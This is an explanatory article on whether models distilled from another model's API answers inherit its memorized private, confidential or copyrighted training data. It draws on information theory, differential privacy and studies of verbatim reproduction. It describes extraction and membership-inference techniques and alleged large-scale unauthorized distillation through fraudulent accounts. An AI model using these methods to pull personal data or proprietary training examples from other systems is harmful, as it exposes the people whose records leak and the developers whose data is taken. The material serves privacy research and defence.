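# Whether a model distilled through ordinary queries inherits sensitive training data from its source

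## How a model is distilled through its query interface

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model on the output of another. With language models, a developer can simply send prompts to an existing model, save the answers and train a new model on them. The existing model is the source model (many papers call it the teacher), and the new one is the student model. Developers distill to save money, because a small student can acquire much of a large source's skill without the data collection and computing costs of building the source.

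Language models also reproduce some of their training text word for word, and that text can include a private person's address, an internal company document or a page of a copyrighted novel. If such text appears in the source's answers, it enters the student's training set. The student may then learn to reproduce it, even though its builder never had the original. Experiments can measure how much of this text passes to the student and test the claim that safeguards on the source matter more than the builder's choice of distillation method.

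### From prompts to a trained student

The builder starts by choosing prompts, usually with a particular skill in mind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an approximate example of the prompts that suspected distillers sent it in bulk. The example tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it. An ordinary query is a prompt like this, written to get a useful answer and not to make the model reveal training data.

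Researchers often choose prompts differently from commercial distillers. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used one million web passages on which they had already trained the source. Each passage was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave the source the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 206, so each prompt was an ideal cue for recalling a training passage. Commercial distillers seldom have such cues, so results from this design may not carry over to them.

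A program then sends the prompts through the source's application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with the model, and stores each prompt with its answer. Many builders want the source's written reasoning as well as its conclusion, since a student can also train on the intermediate steps.

The builder then filters the collection, removing refusals, duplicates, malformed text and wrong answers. Automatic tests can check code, and a model can grade the rest. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used Claude itself to score and filter training data. Because these filters select for quality, a correct, fluent answer that contains a real person's email address will pass unless the builder checks separately for personal data.

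Finally, the builder trains the student, normally by fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that can already process language. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a student with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on text from a source with 12 billion. On a standard test of predicting the final word of a passage, the student was correct 56.65% of the time, compared with 51.85% for a model of the same size that they fine-tuned on the original web text.

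Some builders use the source as a grader instead. The student produces answers, the source scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way. Scores contain far less text than written answers, so little of a memorized passage can reach the student through them.

### Two training objectives

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the prompt is "The patient was born in". The source has seen the patient's record. The probabilities, invented for illustration, are these:

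| Next token | Source | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| York | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hull | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In text-only distillation (also called hard or sequence-level distillation), the student trains on the words the source writes. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for each token the source wrote. If the source writes "Leeds" and the student gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The program then adjusts the student to reduce the loss, which raises its probability for "Leeds" towards 1. The calculation doesn't use the source's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. For a longer answer, the program adds up the losses over all the tokens.

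Probability distillation (also called soft or logit-level distillation) uses the whole source column. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the source's. With p for the source's probability of a token and q for the student's, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). Here that gives

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085,

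and it falls to zero only when the student's column matches the source's exactly. Borkar and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, using a setting called temperature. At their value of 2, the source's column in the example would become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely tokens count for more.

If a builder sent the same prompt thousands of times and the source picked its tokens at random according to its probabilities, "Leeds" would come back about 70% of the time. The average cross-entropy would then equal the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so both objectives would push the student towards the same probabilities. But builders rarely repeat a prompt thousands of times, and a single answer doesn't show the probability the source gave it.

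With an interface that returns only text, an outsider can train only on the cross-entropy objective. Borkar and colleagues likewise write that text-only training suits "black-box APIs", where the source's full probabilities are unavailable. Some interfaces return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which gives an outsider part of the distribution. A company distilling its own model can read the full distribution and choose its objective.

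### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training example, exactly or nearly so. Borkar and colleagues test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training example and having it continue with the most likely token at every step. They count the example as memorized if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. This test can miss sensitive information that is short or reworded. A phone number takes up only a few tokens, and a model could reveal a diagnosis in a paraphrase that matches no training sentence.

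A student may also reproduce text for reasons unrelated to its source. A well-known software license, for instance, appears in almost any large collection of web text. Researchers therefore train a comparison model of the same size without using the source's outputs. They count an example as inherited memorization if the source and the student both reproduce it but the comparison model does not.

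Extraction means getting training text out of a model. An attacker may write prompts to do this, for example by supplying the opening of a document and asking for the rest. Someone sending ordinary queries can also receive memorized text without trying to, and this is the case that matters for distillation.

Membership inference tests whether a record the tester already holds was in the training data. The tester looks for signs in the model's behavior, such as an unusually high probability for the record's exact wording. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A successful test can do harm without revealing any text. For example, if the training set came from one clinic's patients, confirming that a person's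 record was in it discloses that the person was a patient there.

### What counts as sensitive

Four kinds of training data matter here. Personal data includes names, contact details, health records and anything else about an identifiable person. Confidential documents include internal reports, unpublished code and files containing passwords. Copyrighted text may be public, in which case the concern is reproduction without permission. The developer's own training examples, such as demonstrations that paid experts wrote to teach the source how to answer, may be trade secrets that were expensive to produce, even if they contain nothing private.

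A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a user's message, is not on this list. The model receives it as input when answering and did not learn it in training, so leaking it is a different failure from leaking training data. The same is true of other users' conversations, unless the developer trained on them.

A student model can leak personal data that was in the prompts, which is easy to mistake for data inherited from the source. Anyone tracing a leak to the source has to rule this out. In the September threat report, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their own models and their customers into Claude and trained on the responses. Those sessions contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. If a student trained on these exchanges later produced one of the email addresses,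 the address could have come from the prompt even if it was never in Claude's training data.

### How common the practice is

Much distillation is permitted. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Borkar and colleagues cite as examples Google's Gemma models and the series that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, into models as small as 1.5 billion.

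The prohibited form of distillation breaks the source provider's terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all based in China, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, and Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory between April and June. By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million.

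| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026, with period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none listed | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none listed | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
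| Xiaomi | none listed | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The broadest accusation comes from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, in an advisory issued on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

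China's government rejects all these claims. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson urging the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the agency's questions. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report the commerce ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by US companies.

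In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reported the exchange. But Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3 came out, which is still a short time to train a whole model but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers complained that month of a lack of evidence.

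The later documents give more detail, but some of it is inconsistent. The September advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet both came out after that period. In its February post, Anthropic describes the network addresses, request metadata and similar signals on which it bases its attributions, but does not reproduce them.

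The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic believes that most of Zhipu's requests over one ten-day stretch were for cleaning up text already collected. The counts do show how many chances memorized text may have had to appear. If one answer in 100,000 contained a memorized passage (an invented rate), 16 million answers would contain 160 of them. Anthropic lists skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use as the targets, so most of the prompts were probably ordinary queries in the sense used here.

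### The stages an item must pass

For a student to inherit a readable piece of training data through the source's answers, four things have to happen in order:

1. The source memorizes the item during its own training.
2. The source emits the item in an answer to one of the builder's prompts.
3. The builder's filter keeps that answer.
4. The student retains the item after training, well enough to reproduce it.

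The chance that an item passes from the source's training data to the student is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. For example, if a source has memorized a million passages, the builder's prompts bring out one in a thousand of them, the filter keeps 80% of those, and the student retains one in fifty of what remains, then 16 passages get through. These rates are made up, but whatever the real rates are, cutting any single one to a tenth cuts the result to a tenth. The source's developer can act on memorization and emission, which affects every student at once. Each builder controls filtering and retention, but may have no reason to look for someone else's sensitive data.

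## Why the student can learn no more than the source's answers reveal

A builder who works through the query interface never sees the source's training data or weights, so the student can learn about that data only through the source's answers. A result in information theory called the data processing inequality shows that the student can contain no more information about the data than the answers do. This holds for any source and any training method, as long as the student has no other route to the data.

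### The chain from training data to student

The source's training data D, the trained source T, the collected answers Y and the trained student S form a chain, D → T → Y → S, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The developer can generate answers from T without using D again, and the builder can train S on Y without using T again.

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells an observer about another. It is the average drop in uncertainty about the first on learning the second, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols,

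I(D;Y) = H(D) − H(D|Y),

where H(D) is the uncertainty about D beforehand and H(D|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y.

Suppose the only unknown in D is whether one patient's record gives the birthplace as Leeds or York, and both are equally likely. H(D) is then 1 bit. The source memorizes the record with probability 0.8. If it does, its answers include the birthplace with probability 0.25, and the student retains an included birthplace with probability 0.5. These rates are illustrative and the same for both cities. The answers contain the birthplace with probability 0.2. When they do, the uncertainty drops to zero, and otherwise it stays at 1 bit, so H(D|Y) is 0.8 bits and I(D;Y) is 0.2 bits.

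| What an observer can examine | Chance that it contains the birthplace | Mutual information with D | Chance of naming the right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (T) | 0.8 | 0.8 bits | 90% |
| Answers (Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| Student (S) | 0.1 | 0.1 bits | 55% |

The numbers fall from row to row, and the data processing inequality guarantees that they can never rise:

I(D;S) ≤ I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;T).

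Together, Y and S carry I(D;Y) + I(D;S|Y) bits about D, which is the information in Y plus whatever S adds to it. S adds nothing, because the builder made it from Y and from choices unrelated to D, such as a random seed. The total is therefore I(D;Y). It also equals I(D;S) + I(D;Y|S). Mutual information is never negative, so I(D;S) can't exceed I(D;Y). The difference, I(D;Y|S), is the information about D in Y that the student did not retain, which is 0.1 bits in the example. The same argument one step earlier in the chain gives I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;T).

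Y must contain everything the source returned, including any token probabilities and any scores it gave the student's work. Probability distillation can therefore start from a more informative Y than text-only distillation. But once Y is fixed, no training objective can extract more information about the source's training data than Y contains.

The builder may also choose each prompt after reading earlier answers. Let Y be the full record of prompts and answers. The first prompt has no connection to D, and each later one depends only on earlier exchanges, so the prompts add no information about D beyond what earlier answers revealed. A builder who notices a fragment of a private document and asks for the next page will probably collect more of it, which raises I(D;Y), but I(D;Y) still limits what the student can learn about D.

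### When the student has other training data

Few students train on the source's answers alone. Most start as models already trained on much of the public web, and builders often add their own documents. We call all this other data A.

Suppose now that the birthplace never appears in the answers, so I(D;Y) is zero, but a public web page gives it, and both developers trained on that page. The student may state the birthplace perfectly well. I(D;S) is then greater than I(D;Y), and the simple inequality fails. The version that survives is

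I(D;S|A) ≤ I(D;Y|A) ≤ I(D;T|A).

Someone who already has the source's answers A learns nothing more about its training data D from the student S. In the example, I(D;S|A) is zero because A already contains the birthplace.

Discussions of distillation often omit this condition, which affects how to read experiments. Borkar and colleagues prompted the source with the openings of training passages, so the prompts already contained part of D. The bound for their design covers only what the answers add to those openings. Their comparison model, trained without the source's outputs, is a practical substitute for conditioning on A.

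Other data can also make the answers more revealing. Suppose an answer mentions that patient 4417 was born in Leeds, and a public register links that number to a name. Neither text alone connects the person to the city, but a student trained on both might. The conditional bound allows this, since I(D;Y|A) measures what the answers reveal to someone who holds the register. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give such linkage as a reason why removing names from a dataset protects people poorly. A source's developer who checks only the answers will miss it.

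Sensitive data can also reach the student by two routes that bypass the chain. A company distilling its own model can start the student from a trimmed copy of the source's weights, which may carry traces of D that never appeared in any answer. Developers can also give the source extra records while it is teaching. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the source supplies its own next-token probabilities for that text. They found that a tester could infer which records the developer had shown the source during teaching by having the student write new text and comparing the student's token probabilities with those of reference models trained without the record. An audit that lists only the source's training data would miss these records.

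### Differential privacy carries over to the student

The data processing inequality limits what the student can reveal only relative to the answers, and puts no limit on how much the answers themselves reveal. It also applies to average leakage, which can be tiny even when the answers expose one person completely, if they reveal nothing about a million others. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, warn that average experimental results can likewise badly understate the leakage for the most vulnerable records.

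Differential privacy limits the exposure of every record. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

Here M is the procedure that trains the source. A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

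Any student trained on a private source's answers has the same guarantee. Once all the random choices made while sampling answers and training the student are fixed, whether the student ends up with some property, such as reciting a certain sentence, depends only on which source came out of M. The sources that lead to that property form a set R, and the definition limits how much one record can change the probability that M produces a source in R. Averaging over the random choices preserves this limit. Kairouz and colleagues prove a more general version, in which no test on the later item in a chain can achieve a pair of error rates that no test on the earlier item could achieve.

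The guarantee has a condition much like the one for mutual information. Ponomareva and colleagues write that later computation adds no privacy loss only if nobody goes back to the original private data. If a student encounters the record again on the web, the source's guarantee still covers what the student learned through the source, but not what it learned from the web. The guarantee also depends on which model is trained privately. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier system, DistilDP, which trains the source privately, uses it to generate synthetic text and trains a student on that text. DP-OPD itself adds noise to the student's training instead, which protects the records used to train the student but guarantees nothing about the source's training data.

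If the source's training was differentially private, the same guarantee covers one answer or a hundred million, because answering queries does not involve the private data D again. If a developer instead consults D for each answer, adding noise every time, the guarantee weakens as the answers accumulate. Under the basic rule that Kairouz and colleagues cite, k such answers with parameter ε each have a combined parameter of up to kε.

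### What the guarantee allows a membership test to do

For a membership test, the definition becomes a limit on the true positive rate (the share of members that the test correctly flags):

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

If ε = 1 and δ is close to zero, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members (e times 1%). This limit applies to every test on the student, including one that inspects its weights.

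The limit loosens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Most members a test can flag while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

The figure of 99.97% comes from a companion limit, e^ε × (share of members missed) + false positive rate ≥ 1 − δ. When δ is zero, the two limits together cap the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Ponomareva and colleagues call ε below ten reasonable and ε below one strong. At ε = 8 the formal guarantee rules out almost no membership test, so any protection in practice depends on real attacks performing well below the worst case.

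Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because the definition covers only one record, or one user if the developer groups the data by user. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each discuss one relative's illness. If the fact appears in five people's data, an ε of 1 for each person becomes an effective ε of up to 5 for the fact, and the cap in the worked case rises from 2.7% to about 99%.

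The limit also gives outsiders a way to check a developer's claim. If a test reliably exceeds the limit, that is evidence that the true ε is larger than claimed, as *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains for software that produces synthetic networks. For example, if a method flags 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, the true ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, so a claimed value of 1 is wrong. Because students have the same guarantee, the tester can run this check on a student without access to the source. The tester must first establish that the student didn't get the records from somewhere else.

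*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proves that answers alone can leak less than the whole model would for linear generators, which are simple models that multiply random noise by learned parameters. This reduction can persist even when the developer releases unlimited synthetic records. But the paper also proves that the reduction disappears in the worst case, and its setting keeps the random input hidden, whereas a distiller writes the input. An earlier paper on linear regression, also led by Pierquin, *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025), shows that an adversary who controls the input can make a single output leak as much as the guarantee for the entire model permits. Neither paper covers language models, so a developer has no proven reason to expect a better guarantee for the answers than for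 the weights.

### What a person could read in the answers

Under this bound, the student can still reveal more than a person could read in the answers, because Y includes every statistical regularity in the text, some of which would mean nothing to a human reader. A developer who reads all the answers and finds no private sentence has therefore not shown that I(D;Y) is zero.

Information can also be easier to extract from the student than from the source's answers. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) note that, by the data processing inequality, attacks on a student can be no more powerful than attacks on its source. Yet their membership inference attacks worked better on students than on the source's answers, even though the students had trained only on those answers. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the best possible attacks,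 because the attack on the answers fell short of the best possible one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training interpolates between the answers, which makes the information in them easier to extract.

The same effect can occur with readable text. A person's leaked address is hard to find in 16 million saved answers without knowing what to search for. Once a student has learned it, a user might get it by asking about that person by name.

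### Whether a copy adds harm

The source had already exposed whatever the student knows, but this does not prove that the student does no added harm. The best support for that conclusion comes from work on marginal risk, which asks how much a new technology adds to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the misuse of models with public weights. It finds low marginal risk in some cases and too little research to judge in others, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. By the same reasoning, a student that recites a common software license adds almost no risk. A student that gives out someone's address adds fairly little if the source still gives it to anyone who asks.

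The argument weakens when the source's developer controls access. A provider can log queries, limit their number, block some answers and close accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation patterns in its traffic and has tightened verification for the types of account that distillers most often exploit. It also expects that models distilled without permission will probably lack the source's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making that claim, and it was writing about weapons and cyberattacks. But the claim also applies to a filter that removes home addresses from answers, because the filter is separate software that the student's builder doesn't receive.

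If the builder publishes the student's weights, nobody can restore those controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users can easily disable any filter shipped with such a model and that no central party can monitor its use. They add that OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, but could not recall gpt-oss-120b, whose public weights had over 3 million downloads a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the release of weights as irreversible. Even if a source's developer finds and fixes a leak, students trained on the earlier answers will keep repeating the leaked text unless their own builders act.

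Public weights also help an attacker test for membership, because the attacker can compute the student's exact probability for any sentence, unobserved and as often as desired. Jagielski and colleagues note that someone who has copied a model in this way can test for records in the original's training data without querying the original directly. The data processing bound still applies, so inspecting the weights can't reveal more about D than the answers did (given A). The added harm is that more people can inspect the student, and each can make unlimited attempts.

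Moving information can be harmful even if it was never secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information under the norms of a particular setting. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems with long-term memory. Someone may describe an illness on a patients' forum and expect other patients to read it. Training a source on the forum already moves that description out of its setting. If a recruitment company then builds its screening assistant as a student of that source, the description moves again, into a setting where it could lead to the person being denied a job.

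European data protection law also gives reason to assess each model separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, found that personal data used in training can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model doesn't count as anonymous if someone could obtain that data by means reasonably likely to be used, and the Board notes that users sometimes obtain it by accident. The Board leaves the decision to a case-by-case assessment. On that reasoning, a student trained on answers containing real people's details needs its own assessment, whatever regulators decided about the source.

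The harm a copy adds therefore depends on how hard the information was to get before and how widely the student is distributed. The worst case is something like an unlisted phone number that appeared in the source's answers once, to one builder, before the source's developer added a filter. If the student retains the number and the builder publishes the student's weights, anyone who downloads them may be able to extract it.

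## How often models repeat training data in answer to ordinary prompts

Memorized text can reach a student only if the source writes it in an answer. In the most thorough recent test, less than 1% of answers to everyday sentences contained a long copied passage, and most of the copied text was public material such as licenses, code and Bible verses. But distillers collect millions of answers, so even a very rare leak can end up in a student's training set.

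### The first broad measurement

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of copying from training data in answers to benign prompts. They tested leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, a tutorial or a film review.

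The models' developers do not disclose the training data, so the researchers searched for the answers in 10 terabytes of public web text, collected up to March 2022. They counted text as copied if at least 50 consecutive characters matched exactly, and excluded anything that was already in the prompt. The average share of an answer that was copied ranged from 7% for Gemini to 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers also checked about 73,000 real conversations between users and older chatbots, and found similar rates.

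Fifty characters is eight or nine words, so these percentages include a lot of ordinary phrasing. Llama's "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is a stock phrase anyone might write, but one of GPT-4o's matches, a fragment about the frequency of microwaves, appears on only a handful of web pages. Longer matches are better evidence of memorization, and they are much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

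Two comparisons suggest that much of the overlap comes from memorization. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training data ended as for later ones. The researchers also collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the training data ended. The median human text contained no 50-character match, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. The one exception was the average for film reviews, which was more than 7% for humans, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site.

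Expository writing, which explains or informs, produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles averaged over 27% overlap. Copying was especially common in code. The distillation prompts that Anthropic describes are probably more like the expository tasks than the creative ones.

The study used public web text as a proxy for training data. The search missed private sources and anything posted after March 2022, so the true rate of copying was probably higher. This also limits what the study can show about secrets, because the search would not have counted a sentence copied from a confidential document.

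Copying public text can still infringe copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics did so (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*).

### Matches against the complete training data

A few developers publish all of their models' training data, which removes the need for a proxy. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three such models: Comma (7 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (32 billion), and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. They searched each model's complete training data for every output it produced.

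They counted matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls this length the field standard and criticizes a recent paper that counted matches of five words. A good language model can produce short runs of words by chance. Barmina and colleagues cite a test of this from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from within it. At 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.02% of the others.

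Barmina and colleagues compared several kinds of input and sampled ten outputs for each prompt. They removed any everyday or related sentence that appeared in the training data.

| Input | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more | Prompts with such a match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Unseen sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
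| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | does not apply |

The everyday sentences are the closest to ordinary queries. Sentences from related sources produced more long matches in every case, and on the Danish data the rate rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. If the source model trained heavily on a specialty, a builder who sends prompts in that specialty may therefore receive more memorized text than one who sends general prompts.

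With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long match to its training data 41.4% of the time, far more often than when it received the opening of a training document. A low rate on one kind of input therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Most of the matching text produced without a prompt was code and coding exercises.

The researchers inspected a sample of the matches from each setting. Everyday sentences led into Bible passages, reading-comprehension texts and repetitive loops, while an academic sentence might lead into an open-access license notice. The opening of a typical long match occurred many times in the training data, which fits earlier findings that models memorize repeated text more easily. Private documents usually appear only once or a few times, but a passage does not have to be repeated in the training data for a model to reproduce it. With no prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs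 contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data.

These three are base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Barmina and colleagues warn that assistant training could raise or lower the rates. Cooper notes that chatbots tend not to emit training data under the standard tests, which suggests a decrease. Aerni and colleagues tested assistants, and their results are at least compatible with the new ones. They found matches of 100 characters in about 2.5% of answers. Fifty tokens is 150 to 200 characters, so the rate at 50 tokens must have been lower.

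Rates also differ between models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorization rose steadily with model size within a family, but that models of similar size from different families differed widely. The code model StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo 3 memorized less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. A builder therefore can't infer a source model's memorization rate from its size alone.

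The choice of training data probably matters too. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.78-billion-parameter model on data they had permission to use. For some restricted Danish sources, they used questions and summaries derived from the documents instead of the documents themselves. Two audits found a negligible share of memorized responses.

### What developers report about their own models

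Some developers publish memorization figures when they release a model. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google ran the same kind of test as Borkar and colleagues, with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, on over 700,000 training documents. A continuation counted as exactly memorized if every token matched and as approximately memorized if it differed by no more than 10%. The newer Gemini models memorized much less than Google's earlier models. Google also scanned the memorized outputs automatically for personal information and found none.

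The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models with public weights, describes similar results. Approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a check for exact copies alone would have missed nearly all the memorized text.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate. The developers report only that they filtered the training data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal information. Anyone considering Gemma 4 as a source has less information about memorization than they would for its predecessor.

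These tests may overstate the risk from ordinary queries because they prompt the model with the openings of training documents. They also miss some copying because they compare each output only with the rest of the same document. When Barmina and colleagues used such openings as prompts, 1.0–2.2% of outputs reproduced the document's true continuation, while 9.0–13.6% contained a long match from somewhere in the training data. A test like Google's would not have counted most of the copied passages, because they came from other documents.

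People deliberately trying to extract training data have recovered passages of copyrighted books from production models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

### The developer's own training examples

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, uses a smaller set of chosen examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models can reproduce these examples closely, even when the prompt contains no part of any of them.

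Chat models use special markers to show where a user's message begins. Developers typically introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model associates them with post-training examples. Barbero and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote a user's question and then answered it. The researchers did this a million times and compared the results with the model's published set of 939,000 post-training examples.

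Character matching, which counts the characters that differ between two texts, made copying look negligible. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. Character matching gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. An embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, scored the same pair at 0.99. The researchers estimate that character matching undercounts this kind of copying at least tenfold.

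The tenfold figure depends on what counts as a copy. The researchers chose their similarity threshold of 0.95 by inspecting examples, and two textbook problems of the same type can be very similar without one being copied from the other. A close paraphrase of a training example may be as useful to a competitor as the original, but exact wording matters more for a person's address or a page of a novel.

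To test how useful the output was, Barbero and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of the generated examples. They trained a second copy on the original post-training data.

| Test | Score with original data | Score with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
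| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The generated data performed about as well overall, except on following instructions, where the researchers suspect it had too few relevant examples. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the generated text, which may partly explain how well it performed.

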